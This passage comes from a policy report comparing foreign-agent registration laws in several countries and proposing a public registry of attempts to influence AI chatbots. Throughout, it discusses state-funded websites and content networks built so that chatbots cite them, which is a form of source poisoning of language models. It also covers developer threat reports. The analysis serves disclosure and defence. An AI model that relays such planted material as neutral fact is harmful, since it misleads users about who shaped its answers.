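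The scheme's reach also depends on which countries the government names. It started with Russia and Iran on the enhanced tier, and the reply to a member of Parliament who asked in March 2026 which countries had been named, as published on Parallel Parliament, mentioned only those two. A consultant for a Chinese ministry who met only a developer would fall outside both tiers. In the United States, the PAID OFF Act would also treat certain countries differently, but only by removing exemptions.

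### Australia's scheme and the 2024 review

Australia came closest to copying FARA. According to *Chapter 4* of a 2024 review by the Australian Parliament's intelligence and security committee, the government's original bill had a similar scope to FARA and would have had "an exceptionally wide application". The Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme Act, which Parliament passed in 2018, is narrower. Its definition of foreign principals covers foreign governments and political parties, along with entities and individuals related to them, but not private companies without such ties.

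Under Australia's scheme, registrable work includes lobbying, communications and payments. Communications activity means distributing material to the public or a section of it, or producing material for that purpose. As in Britain, the work must have a domestic political aim. The Department of Finance's *Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme regulatory functions* describes the people covered as those who act "for the purpose of political or governmental influence". Under the Act, influence on the public counts only when it relates to a federal election, a federal government decision, proceedings in Parliament or a similar process.

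Unlike Britain, Australia requires publishers to label their material as well as register. A firm has 14 days to register after taking on registrable work, and deliberately failing to do so can bring up to five years in prison. The Act's exemptions include diplomatic work, legal advice, humanitarian aid and some commercial dealings.

The scheme has worked poorly. The committee that reviewed it was worried that few people had registered and that there was little compliance and enforcement work (Parliament of Australia, 2024). It called for substantial reform and warned that "mere tinkering will not be sufficient". The Australian Government agreed and promised significant reforms.

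The basic framework nevertheless remains in place. The Department of Finance still lists the 2018 Act as the scheme's legislation, alongside a ministerial statement of expectations from March 2026. The Australian Attorney-General's Department published its *2024-2025 Annual Report on the Operation of the Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme* in February 2026.

Australia's experience suggests that better definitions may not be enough to address content aimed at models. Its scheme covers publishing, requires labels and carries prison penalties, but few people registered and the authorities did little to enforce it. FARA had similar problems before 2017. Regulators who seldom look for lobbyists are unlikely to find out who owns an anonymous website.

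### Canada's new register

Canada's Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Act became law in 2024, but its register could not open without regulations and a commissioner. The Canada Gazette's *Order Fixing August 4, 2026 as the Day on Which Part 4* (2026) brought the Act into force on that date, except for certain provisions. Canadian Lawyer's *Federal government launches foreign influence public registry* reports that people must register a new arrangement within 14 days and had until October 3 to register older ones.

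The Act applies to arrangements with a foreign principal that concern a political or governmental process in Canada. Foreign principals can be governments, political parties or "economic entities", according to *Registration Requirements under the Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Act* (2026), CCCC's advice to Christian charities. Economic entities are essentially businesses that a foreign state controls or largely owns. *Canada's Foreign Agent Registry is Here* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, lists three kinds of covered work: communicating with public office holders, spreading information in Canada by any means, and distributing money, items or services.

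Canada's rule on information is unusually broad. The British and Australian laws cover communication with the public, but the Canadian definition doesn't mention the public. It covers communicating or disseminating information related to the political process, or causing someone else to do so. A consultant who persuaded a developer to have its chatbot repeat a ministry's account of a pending Canadian decision could be said to cause the developer to disseminate that account. The drafters did not have this case in mind, and the Commissioner might read the clause more narrowly. Still, its wording fits influence through an intermediary better than FARA's "section of the public" does.

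The definition has no exception for labelled material. Governments and parliamentary bodies acting within their official mandates don't have to register. Lawyers have no explicit exemption, but the Federation of Law Societies of Canada's *Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Regime Comes into Force* refers members to an interpretation bulletin on how the rules apply to legal work.

Canada also has the civil fines that FARA lacks. McLennan Ross' *Registry of Foreign Influence Activities Now in Effect*, another law firm's notice, reports a maximum financial penalty of C$1 million and says that violators also risk criminal prosecution. The Commissioner can therefore fine a careless firm without a criminal prosecution. C$1 million is a large sum for a small web agency, but it is less than most national advertising campaigns cost per quarter and less than one monthly payment under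 Clock Tower X's June 2026 contract. The register has been open for only four months, so it is too early to tell whether the fines make people register.

### France's register

France assigned its foreign influence register to an existing public ethics body, the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP), which also supervises domestic lobbying. HATVP opened the register on October 1, 2025 under a law of July 2024. According to HATVP's *Entry into force of the framework for regulating foreign influence in France*, people must register within 15 working days of meeting the conditions. Since January 2026, they must also declare their activities and how they are funded, and HATVP will publish those declarations too.

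The duty applies to people who act for a foreign principal "in order to influence a decision or the conduct of a public policy" (Latham & Watkins, *French HATVP Opens Register on Transparency of Foreign Influence Activities*, 2026). The official text, *LOI no 2024-850 du 25 juillet 2024* (Journal officiel, 2024), requires them to declare their "activités d'influence" to HATVP, including contact with politicians and officials, raising or giving money, and any communication aimed at the public. A paid website can therefore count even if its operator never meets an official, and labelling the site does not remove the duty.

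The French law counts France's foreign policy as public policy, so it can cover pages aimed at AI models about a distant border dispute if the client wants to change the French position. But EU member states are not foreign principals under the law, so a firm that published pages to influence French policy would have to register the work if its client were Serbia's government but not if it were Hungary's.

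Someone who fails to declare their work risks up to three years in prison and a fine of €45,000, and companies face higher fines. Diplomats are exempt. HATVP's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) presents the register as a new extension of the authority's duties. HATVP benefits from having run a lobbying register for years, with staff who already check declarations, but that experience mostly concerns people who approach officials, which is different work from searching for undeclared websites.

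### Three versions of an EU directive

In December 2023, the European Commission proposed a directive that would require anyone who lobbies in the EU for a non-EU government to register. Each member state would have to write the directive's rules into its own law. According to The Brussels Times, only 16 of the 27 member states regulate lobbying in general, and this encourages lobbyists to work from the countries with the least oversight.

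The proposal has not yet become law. The European Parliament adopted its amendments on November 27, 2025, by 392 votes to 88 with 133 abstentions. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its own position on December 2, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Transparency of interest representation*, 2026). The two now have to negotiate a common text, and the member states will then need time to pass their own laws.

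Whether the directive will cover web content depends on how it defines "interest representation activity". The Commission's definition, reproduced by EU Monitor, covers activities meant to influence policy, legislation or public decisions, and its examples include "communication or advertising campaigns". The European Parliament's *Establishing harmonised requirements in the internal market on transparency of interest representation* (2025) keeps such campaigns and adds those "on digital platforms or via social media". A network of websites written for chatbots fits that wording if its purpose is to change European policy.

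Member states have moved to narrow the definition of interest representation. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive on Transparency of Interest Representation* (2025), a compromise draft from June of that year, redefined it as "communication with public officials" and deleted a passage that included influencing policy through public opinion. A social media message to an official would still count, but a website for the general public would not.

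The Council's final position clarifies the definition again. The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the position leaves enforcement to the member state "whose public officials are targeted". This suggests that governments still have contact with officials in mind, since a campaign aimed at chatbot users may not target any official. If Parliament gives way on the definition, the directive will not cover content aimed at models. The Council wants the directive to set a minimum, however, so member states could still do more, and France could keep its rule on communication with the public.

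The June 2025 draft settles some questions that FARA leaves open. It excludes online intermediary services and other "ancillary" work, such as printing brochures, so an ordinary web host would not have to register. It protects academic research unless the work is done for a foreign government with the clear purpose of influencing policy. It also bans schemes to get around the rules, including secret payments and companies set up to hide a link to a foreign government. Copying the Tenet Media arrangement to lobby European officials would be a good example of such a scheme.

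Parliament's version would give each registrant a unique European number. Agents could put that number in a machine-readable label, and a chatbot could use it to look up the sponsor. Under the Council's plan, national registers would exchange information automatically, so a firm in Dublin would register once and Ireland would notify the other countries where it planned to work.

Parliament wants regulators to warn an organisation before they punish it. The Council would drop the proposal's upper limits on penalties and let each country set its own penalties, as long as they are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". This could recreate the differences between countries that the directive is meant to remove, because firms could set up where fines are low.

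All three versions of the directive concern only decisions within the EU. Havas Media Germany managed Israel's American campaign from Frankfurt, but the directive would not make it register that work, because the pages were meant for Americans. According to the June draft, other countries' laws don't cover lobbying in Europe. The directive likewise doesn't cover lobbying aimed at countries outside the EU, and a government can use these gaps by targeting one country's public from an office in another.

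### The five test cases abroad

Each test case in the table is set in the country in question instead of the United States. In these versions, the policy dispute concerns a pending decision by that country's government, and the client in the column for Britain's enhanced tier is a specified Russian or Iranian body.

| Test case | UK general tier | UK enhanced tier | Australia | Canada | France | EU proposal |
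|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid publisher with labelled sites | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a non-EU client | Only under Parliament's version |
| Offshore network | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Arguable | Probably not | Probably not |
| Embassy request | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Private consultant | No | Yes, but probably unpublished | Probably not | Arguable | Probably not | Arguable under Parliament's version |
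| Licensed broadcaster | Probably not | Yes, if the body directs a deal in Britain | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

The paid publisher avoids registration under Britain's general tier only because its sites carry a clear label. In Australia, Canada and France, the label doesn't affect whether it must register. Under the Council's June 2025 draft, the publisher would have no duties because it doesn't communicate with officials.

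The British and Australian duties apply to activities in those countries, while the offshore network operates abroad. A lawyer could argue that publishing a page "takes place" wherever people read it. Canada's law best supports that argument, because it concerns the spread of information in Canada. But a Canadian fine would have as little effect in Moscow as a New York indictment. Britain's enhanced tier adds some pressure on local helpers, since a British firm that built links for the network on a Russian agency's instructions would face up to five years in prison for not registering.

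Every regime exempts diplomats for their official work, and the Council's June draft extends the exemption to foreign officials generally when they exercise official authority. The regimes also mostly regulate approaches to the host government, and an embassy that writes to a developer isn't approaching that government.

Whether the private consultant is covered depends largely on whether the law requires the target to be an official. Britain's general tier covers private communication only when it goes to listed officials, and the Council's June draft is narrower still. In Australia, the consultant might count as producing material for the public if he supplied documents that he expected the chatbot to repeat, but a conversation alone would probably not be enough. The same is true under French law, which refers to communication aimed at the public. Parliament's version of the directive covers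 "organising or participating in meetings" to influence policy, without specifying who else must attend. Read literally, that could include a meeting with a developer if the consultant hoped that the chatbot's answers would shift European policy. He could argue that the link was too remote, as a defendant might under FARA.

Companies normally sell archives to earn money rather than to influence a particular decision, so the broadcaster probably has nothing to register under the ordinary rules. That could change if a government told the broadcaster's local subsidiary to license material at a low price to influence a pending vote. Investigators would need evidence of the instruction, because the licence itself would look the same. Britain's enhanced tier avoids that problem for specified Russian and Iranian bodies because it applies regardless of political purpose. Elsewhere, a broadcaster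 could license years of articles about a country's politics to a developer without the sale appearing in any of these registers.

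## Free speech limits and the risk of misuse

Britain's enhanced tier makes people report almost anything they do in Britain on Russia's or Iran's instructions. A US law that broad would be open to challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak as well as its power to silence them. Congress has the most freedom to require paid agents of foreign states to register, and the least to make developers reveal who contacts them. Critics also object that officials can use foreign agent laws against domestic opponents, and recent events give that objection some support.

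### How courts judge compelled disclosure

US courts apply different tests to different disclosure laws. If a law regulates speech because of its content, the government must usually show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Few laws survive this "strict scrutiny". A law that applies regardless of the message faces an intermediate test, under which it must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. When a law makes people reveal their donors or associates, courts apply "exacting scrutiny", which requires the disclosure rule to closely fit its purpose. Courts are most lenient when a law requires businesses to state plain facts about their own services.

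In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. A federal law required the Post Office to hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it. Corliss Lamont, a former director of the American Civil Liberties Union, sued when the Post Office held his copy of the *Peking Review* (Petti, *The War on 'Foreign Influence'*, 2024). The Court ruled for him, holding that the government may not require people to return a card before they can receive lawful mail.

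In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld FARA's use of the term "political propaganda." Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain, but the statute classed them as political propaganda and he feared for his reputation. Congress had not restricted the films, and the Court considered the statutory definition neutral.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) is less favourable to labels. California had required pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post notices the state had written. Unlicensed centres also had to state in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages, that they had no licence. The Court held that a law dictating the words of a notice normally regulates the content of speech. Even a requirement to post a plain factual notice is invalid if the state can't show that it addresses a real harm, or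 if the burden is too heavy.

In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California requirement that charities give the state the names of their major donors. The state collected the names from tens of thousands of charities but seldom used them to investigate fraud, and it had not seriously considered narrower methods.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Texas and Florida social media laws, the Supreme Court explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that a state may not override those choices to get a balance of views it prefers. The Court left lower courts to decide whether requiring platforms to explain each removal would burden their speech too heavily.

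### Registration by a paid agent

Registration is the safest of the three duties because it depends on whom someone works for, not on what they say. The best recent support is *United States v. Romain*, which the federal appeals court in Atlanta decided in August 2026 in an opinion by Chief Judge William Pryor. Aleksandr Ionov, a Russian who reported to his country's security service, had asked members and a former member of the African People's Socialist Party, a Florida group, to publish pro-Russian statements. In 2022 he also asked them to protest at Meta's offices against the company's treatment of Russians. A jury convicted them of conspiring to violate § 951, the separate notification law for agents of foreign governments.

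The defendants argued that the government had punished political speech. Judge Pryor applied intermediate scrutiny because § 951 covers everything an agent does for any foreign government. He upheld the convictions, noting that people may say whatever they like once they have notified the Attorney General.

The ruling does not settle whether FARA would survive a First Amendment challenge. Section 951 requires only a notice, while FARA requires public filings, contracts and copies of what the agent distributes. FARA's definition of political activities also refers to subjects such as US policy, which gives a challenger an argument for stricter review. A federal judge in New York rejected a First Amendment challenge to FARA in the case of Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst (Setty, 2026, *NY Judge Rejects 1st Amendment Challenge In FARA Case*). But the Justice Department has since halted the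 prosecution under an agreement (Law360, *DOJ To Drop Foreign Agent Case Against Ex-CIA Analyst*), so an appeals court is unlikely to review that decision.

*Bonta* is a smaller obstacle here. California kept donors' names that it rarely needed, whereas FARA is meant to make agents' relationships with foreign principals public, and journalists used FARA filings to trace Clock Tower X's websites to Israel. A disclosure duty limited to people paid by a foreign state would fit that purpose more closely than FARA's current definition, which also covers people who act without pay at the request of private foreigners.

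### A label on a web page

A label carries more legal risk because the agent has to publish words that the government chose. *Meese* helps defend a label requirement, although the case concerned a term in the statute and not every kind of label. A line that names the firm and the foreign ministry states a fact about the page's source and takes up little space. The label FARA requires is therefore much easier to defend than California's notices in 13 languages.

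The government would still need evidence of a real problem to justify stricter rules. It could cite Perplexity's answer on military cooperation, which relied on Allyvia, a site run for Israel. Moving the label to the top of the page would address part of that problem with little burden on the agent. A machine-readable tag would be even less of a burden, since human readers would never see it. By contrast, a label reading "hostile propaganda" would lose the neutrality the Court relied on in *Meese*.

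Congress would have a weaker case for requiring chatbots to repeat the label, because the developer isn't the ministry's agent and the law would add words to the developer's own product. An order to keep labelled pages out of search results unless the user asked for them would closely resemble the postal scheme in *Lamont*. A developer could exclude those pages voluntarily, because the First Amendment restricts only the government.

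### A reporting duty for developers

A duty on developers to report who tried to influence them is the hardest to defend. The main justification for FARA does not apply to a company that has not agreed to work for any foreign government. *Moody* also suggests that some of a developer's choices about what its chatbot tells users count as the company's own expression, though the Supreme Court has not decided whether they do. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the First Amendment also protects choices that a company leaves to an AI tool.

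A log of requests would not require the developer to change any answer, so it is less intrusive than the Texas and Florida laws. *Bonta* poses the bigger danger, because the log would expose private correspondence. Suppose an exiled journalist writes to a developer because its chatbot repeats her government's lies about her. If developers had to name everyone who asked for a change, that government could find her in the log.

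In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and foreign political interference. The companies would have had to take positions on contested labels. A disclosure law should therefore require AI developers to report facts, such as which government wrote to them, when, and what it asked for, but not to judge whether the request was manipulation. Limiting the duty to requests from foreign governments and their paid agents would also protect the exiled journalist. These limits would considerably improve the law's chances in court, but the Supreme Court has not approved anything close to it.

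### FARA's reach over nonprofits

ICNL's *Foreign Agents Registration Act* argues that the law is so broad and vague that people have repeatedly "weaponized" it against nonprofits and activists. The one court decision on what counts as a "request" under the law offers little practical help, according to Covington's guide.

The department's advisory opinions, which ICNL summarises, show why a small organisation might struggle to predict whether it must register. In 2023 the department told a US nonprofit that taught foreign languages to register for planned cultural projects, because its contract required it to link historical topics to current issues. In March 2024 it told another US group to register for working with a foreign party and government office, although the group denied acting at anyone's order or request. But that same month it exempted a US nonprofit with a grant from a foreign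 nonprofit, because the donor did not significantly influence the work.

Serving a general public interest may not help either. In a case described by Morrison Foerster, the requester argued that a foreign nonprofit's clean-energy work would benefit the whole world, but the department found that the work would serve US interests "only incidentally". An AI safety group based abroad could expect a similar answer if it claimed to work for humanity.

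Journalists have a related worry. Prosecutors alleged that Terry texted questions to a South Korean official and later published an article broadly consistent with his answers. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objected in *United States v. Terry* that this looks much like ordinary reporting. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues more broadly, in *Knight Institute and ACLU Urge Court to Construe Foreign Agent Registration Act*, that loose definitions let officials target people for their views. Neither argument persuaded the judge to dismiss the indictment, but a reporter deciding whether to call an embassy may care more about avoiding an indictment than about winning at trial.

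### Senator Cruz's letter on AI policy

On November 21, 2024, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Justice Department about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that studies AI policy. The law firm Wiley's *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024) summarises the letter. Cruz alleged that the Centre had tried to shape US policy without registering. His examples included co-hosting a conference on AI safety testing in San Francisco, answering federal agencies' public requests for comment, testifying at a Senate forum and lobbying policymakers. He called its US branch a shell with a virtual office and foreign leadership, and asked for the department's correspondence with the Centre.

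Much of this work was public, and some of it responded to invitations from the US government. Wiley's summary mentions no allegation that a foreign state paid for or directed it. The theory still has some basis under FARA, because a foreign nonprofit is a foreign principal and its US branch could be its agent. The academic exemption might not help if the work counted as political. The letter is good evidence that the statute lets a politician make a serious accusation against a research group for openly participating in a policy debate, but it doesn't show that the department agreed with the accusation.

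### The September 2026 warning

On September 16, 2026, the Justice Department issued a press release about the penalties for unregistered foreign agents. The introduction to a podcast from the legal site Just Security, *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (Aaron and Hickey, 2026), called it "unusual". In the passage quoted in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, the department described FARA and § 951 as laws for people who act as agents, and said they help stop foreign governments from using covert funding and false affiliations to "illegally influence public debate, suborn sedition, or interfere with official proceedings". The department also acknowledged First Amendment protections.

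Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, reads the release as a threat to opponents of AI and data centres. He quotes its references to "any public activity" and "public demonstrations", and cites its timing as evidence. Two days before the release, President Trump had posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. In June, Senator Tom Cotton had asked the department to investigate foreign influence on opposition to AI infrastructure, and complained that it had charged nobody under FARA in the network he described. Senior House Republicans had asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing on the same subject.

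Klippenstein acknowledges that the release names no protests, so his link to data centres is an inference. Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026) treats the same release as a threat to people protesting against the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba. The two readings make it harder to believe that the department was aiming only at AI critics, and they support the complaint that a loosely worded warning can frighten many groups at once. Klippenstein overstates the law when he suggests that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals must notify the government, since both laws require an agency relationship.

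Cotton's letter shows how broad that relationship can be. In it, he accused the US nonprofit network of Neville Roy Singham, an American technology businessman based in Shanghai, of taking China's money. FARA treats an American who lives abroad as a foreign principal. If Singham is legally domiciled in Shanghai, groups that campaign against data centres at his request might have to register even if the Chinese government is not involved.

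The presidential memorandum of September 2025 adds to the concern. Mayer Brown explains that it directs investigators towards possible FARA charges against, among others, nongovernmental organisations and Americans with "close ties" to foreign governments, citizens or foundations. Such ties are common among researchers, charities and immigrant families. Since February 2025, the department's policy has been to reserve criminal charges for conduct like spying. This offers some protection, but an Attorney General can withdraw the policy with another memo.

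### State foreign agent laws

States have started to write their own versions of FARA. *State FARA Laws Pose Unique Constitutional Challenges* (Langton, 2026) lists laws that Texas, Nebraska, Louisiana, Arkansas and Oklahoma passed in 2025, and similar bills in several other states. Langton expects early lawsuits to target the states whose laws differ most from FARA.

Texas's law is a likely candidate for a free speech challenge because it goes beyond disclosure and bars lobbyists from taking pay for work on behalf of foreign adversaries. The other four states leave out federal exemptions, such as those for commercial, academic and legal work. Many of the new state laws publicly label people as agents of hostile powers, so those states would struggle to rely on *Meese*. Some also use terms such as "request" without defining them, though a law that carries penalties must make clear what it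 covers.

Federal law may override the state laws altogether, because foreign affairs are mainly a federal responsibility. That depends partly on whether FARA already covers lobbying of state governments on behalf of private foreign clients, which no court has settled. If state laws covered content aimed at models, one firm could face several sets of definitions and labels for the same web page, because the page is available to chatbot users in every state.

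### The Russian and Hungarian laws

Russian officials have defended their country's foreign agent law by pointing to FARA. The 2012 law applied to nonprofits that received foreign money and engaged in "political activity". In *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights found that the law violated freedom of association because its definitions were too vague, the label was stigmatising, and the penalties had forced organisations to close. Russia later extended the status to journalists and other individuals. In *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024), the court concluded that the legislation served to punish and intimidate people and had little to do with transparency.

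Hungary's milder 2017 law required civil society groups that received more than roughly €20,000 a year from abroad to register, name larger donors and describe themselves as foreign-supported in their publications. In *Commission v Hungary* (2020), the European Union's Court of Justice ruled against the law because it treated foreign money as suspicious in itself. The judges accepted that making the funding of influential groups transparent can be a legitimate aim, but Hungary had applied the duty to nearly every organisation above the threshold, whatever its work.

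These judgments do not bind US courts, and FARA differs from both laws in requiring someone to act for a foreign principal, while in Russia and Hungary receiving foreign money was enough. American proposals that drop this requirement would remove the difference. According to the law firm Wiley's *Congressional Spotlight on FARA*, the FRONT Act would make certain tax-exempt organisations register if they receive funds from a "foreign country of concern".

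### The case for stronger disclosure

Supporters of stronger disclosure reply that hidden state money also damages public debate. Petti opposes a broad campaign against foreign influence but gives one of their better examples. In 2016 the United Arab Emirates paid the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, $250,000 for a private study of arms export rules. The think tank then published a report arguing that the Emirates should be able to import drones more easily. The Quincy Institute wants more detailed filings, fines for failing to disclose, and enforcement against think tanks. Witnesses at a House hearing also called for tougher enforcement against nonprofits, mainly because of China, according to Wiley's *Congressional Spotlight on FARA*.

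They can also say that courts have kept the law within limits. Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules* cites a decision that shared staff, shared premises and similar opinions were not enough to make a group an agent. An American who opposes a data centre for the same reasons as Beijing does not become its agent by doing so. This limit helps people who get to court, but it is less useful to a charity that can't afford a lawyer, or that loses its donors when a senator names it in a letter.

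### Whether narrower triggers would help

Congress could weaken the objection by requiring more evidence of a link to a foreign state before the disclosure duty applies. An essay in Duke University's *Barry Essay Series* (2026) recommends narrowing FARA's core definitions and writing a separate statute on foreign digital misinformation. Narrower definitions would help, but a misinformation statute would require officials to decide which claims were false, a problem that disclosure law avoids.

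Congress could usefully add payment by a foreign state to the existing requirement that an agent act for someone else. The Centre for the Governance of AI would then fall outside the law on the facts in Wiley's summary, as would unpaid protesters. A payment test alone would work badly. It would still cover an environmental group that, according to Petti, had to register because of money from a Norwegian development fund, just as the Russian law covered any nonprofit with a foreign grant and a political cause. The law should therefore require the state to pay for particular work and direct it. The definition should also replace "request" with "direction or control", the wording of § 951. A judge found that law's definition of an agent clear enough, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog.

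The payment condition would exclude some real agents. The case against Eileen Wang, the Arcadia mayor, rested on messages in which Chinese officials told her what to post. Section 951 could still cover people like her, because it does not require payment. The condition would also have to cover gifts, as well as money sent through intermediaries. Otherwise, a ministry could avoid it by paying through a shell company, as RT allegedly did with Tenet Media.

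A written contract is easier to prove than a relationship, and it gives the agent clear notice that the law may apply. Clock Tower X and Piro both had contracts. But if Congress made a contract necessary for agency, anyone who wanted secrecy would avoid writing one. Ionov made most of his requests to the African People's Socialist Party in messages and calls. A contract should therefore be strong evidence of agency but not a requirement.

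A payment threshold would protect people who accept a plane ticket or a small speaking fee, but its level matters. Ionov gave the party $500 in July 2015 and $7,000 of a promised $12,000 for a protest tour in 2016. The lobbying law's threshold of $3,500 a quarter would probably have covered the tour, but a threshold of $50,000 would have missed it. A high threshold is particularly unsuitable for content aimed at models, because a firm with an AI writing tool can produce thousands of pages cheaply. Congress could set a low threshold and apply it to the total paid by the same state over a year. Hungary's experience suggests that a threshold does little to make a law fair if the rest of the definition is too broad.

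A law that required both paid work and state direction would cover the firms known to have published for chatbots and leave out most of the people who fear misuse. It would not stop officials from accusing those people. Cotton could still have alleged that Singham's groups took Chinese state money, and the department could still have opened an inquiry. A group ordered to register can ask a judge to review the order, but it has no practical way to appeal an accusation made in a press release.

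## A public registry of attempts to influence models

A public registry would let anyone look up who had tried to change an AI model's answers, on whose behalf, and how. Most of the records that developers, regulators and researchers already publish about AI cover other things, such as chatbot misuse or police demands for users' data. Think tanks, civil liberties groups and Meta's Oversight Board have called for more disclosure, but none has proposed a full registry with rules on who must file, what counts as an attempt, and what happens to people who don't file.

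### What the existing records cover

Some developers publish threat reports about people they have caught misusing their products. OpenAI began doing so in February 2024 and has since reported more than 40 networks that broke its usage policies, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. A campaign can avoid this kind of detection by writing its pages by hand or with another company's model. It may then break none of OpenAI's policies, even if ChatGPT cites the pages every day.

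Threat reports sometimes identify small websites. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes how people in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the International Burke Institute, which presents itself as an Israel-based community of experts. Its site listed at least three Council on Foreign Relations experts who had never heard of it. OpenAI rated the operation's reach at the low end of level three on a six-level scale of how far material spreads across platforms and audiences. The rating doesn't show whether chatbots cited the institute's pages. Meta found that the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers on academic hosting sites, where developers might later collect them as training data.

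OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on government requests cover demands for user data, not demands to change a model's answers. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 "content requests," 620 "non-content requests" and 28 emergency requests for January to June 2026. OpenAI's *Government requests for user data*, which covers the second half of 2025, uses "content requests" to mean search warrants and similar demands for what users typed or received. The transparency page that Anthropic updated in July 2026 has figures for banned accounts and child safety reports, but none for requests to change Claude's answers.

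OpenAI (2025) requires governments that want content removed or restricted to write from an official email address, explain the legal basis and identify the content precisely. They submit these requests through the online portal described in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, so the company could easily count them. This procedure suits a complaint about one identifiable item better than a complaint about how ChatGPT usually describes a border. Informal requests, such as an ambassador's phone call to an executive, would bypass it.

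The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires OpenAI to report orders from member states to remove illegal content or hand over information. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company received none that year. The figure covers only legally binding orders from EU countries, so it would not include an informal email from a ministry in Budapest or a court order from Turkey.

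Two other laws make developers describe their training data. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary from anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe. Under the European Commission's template, developers list the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, with a shorter list for small firms. Most domains in a broad crawl supply only a few pages, so the larger Pravda sites might make such a list, while a new site with a few dozen articles probably would not. If the developer took the pages from Common Crawl, it may only have to name the archive. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a high-level summary of datasets, including their sources or owners and whether the developer bought or licensed them. That could reveal a deal with a state broadcaster. Neither law covers pages that a chatbot looks up while answering, or requests that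 a developer change its chatbot's answers.

Incident databases, which collect reports of harm involving AI, can list even a very small site once journalists have written about it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659* names the Hanover Institute, its alleged backers and the chatbots that cited it. The entry is based on two news articles, one of them published by Politico under the heading "FARA Friday", so the database partly depends on the disclosure law.

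The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor. Its entry, *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives*, is a weaker record because the AI-generated summary names Clock Tower X but none of the firm's websites, and presents the campaign's effect on chatbots as established. Neither database can record a private request that no journalist has discovered.

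### The FTC's draft policy and FDD's proposal

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a draft policy about AI systems that put other aims ahead of accuracy. The FTC enforces a law against deceptive business practices, which can include leaving out an important fact. The FTC argued in the draft that developers have led consumers to expect the best answer a system can give. A developer would therefore be likely to deceive them if it steered its model towards an unexpected ideological aim without prominently disclosing that aim.

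FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) objected that the draft overlooked foreign governments. The think tank wanted the final policy to say that hidden influence by an adversary state can be a material omission, a missing fact that would affect a consumer's decision. It also wanted chatbots to tell users when an answer relies heavily on an adversary's state sources. FDD compared this to the FTC's endorsement guides, which call on people who recommend a product to reveal hidden connections to its seller.

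FDD also asked the FTC to treat records of major data sources as evidence for developers' claims of accuracy. FDD presented this as guidance on good practice rather than a new reporting duty, so the public might never see the records.

FDD cites good evidence that a label on the source page isn't enough. The Pew Research Center found that people who saw an AI summary in Google's search results clicked on its sources only 1 percent of the time. A notice in the chatbot's answer would reach far more people than one in the footer of Allyvia's website.

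But the notice would not appear on answers based on Allyvia, because Israel is not a US adversary. It would also work mainly for retrieval, where the developer knows which pages its chatbot fetched. And someone would have to decide which outlets count as adversarial. FDD names Turkey and Qatar alongside China, Iran and Russia as countries that tailor state media to language models, and many people would dispute a list that grouped all five together. Naming the government that funds an outlet would be more informative and easier to defend than calling the outlet adversarial.

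Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three groups that campaign for free expression online, asked the FTC to withdraw its draft policy statement. One of their legal objections to the draft also applies to FDD's proposal. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law and can't create a new duty. FDD wanted the FTC to "clarify" that developers must label answers based on adversary sources, but the FTC would still have to persuade a court, case by case, that omitting the label was likely to mislead reasonable consumers.

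The three groups also objected that the draft would make developers profess an ideology, under a standard too vague to follow. They compared it to requiring a newspaper to carry a government-approved disclaimer if it put another aim ahead of accuracy. The objection is strong against the FTC's text but weaker against a notice of who funds a source, because the developer can check that fact.

The groups do support some forms of disclosure, such as publishing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives its chatbot before a conversation starts. Those instructions already exist, so publishing them would not force the developer to write anything new. If a developer had added a line about a disputed border at an embassy's request, readers could see the line but not who had asked for it. They could not see requests the developer had refused or had carried out through training.

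### Proposals for threat reports and request logs

Brandt wants AI companies to publish threat reports regularly, as social media companies have learned to do. She argues that the reports would give leads to journalists and researchers and help other companies respond. Her proposal deals with influence operations that developers discover, so it would not cover a diplomat who openly asks for a change. It also lets each company decide what to publish.

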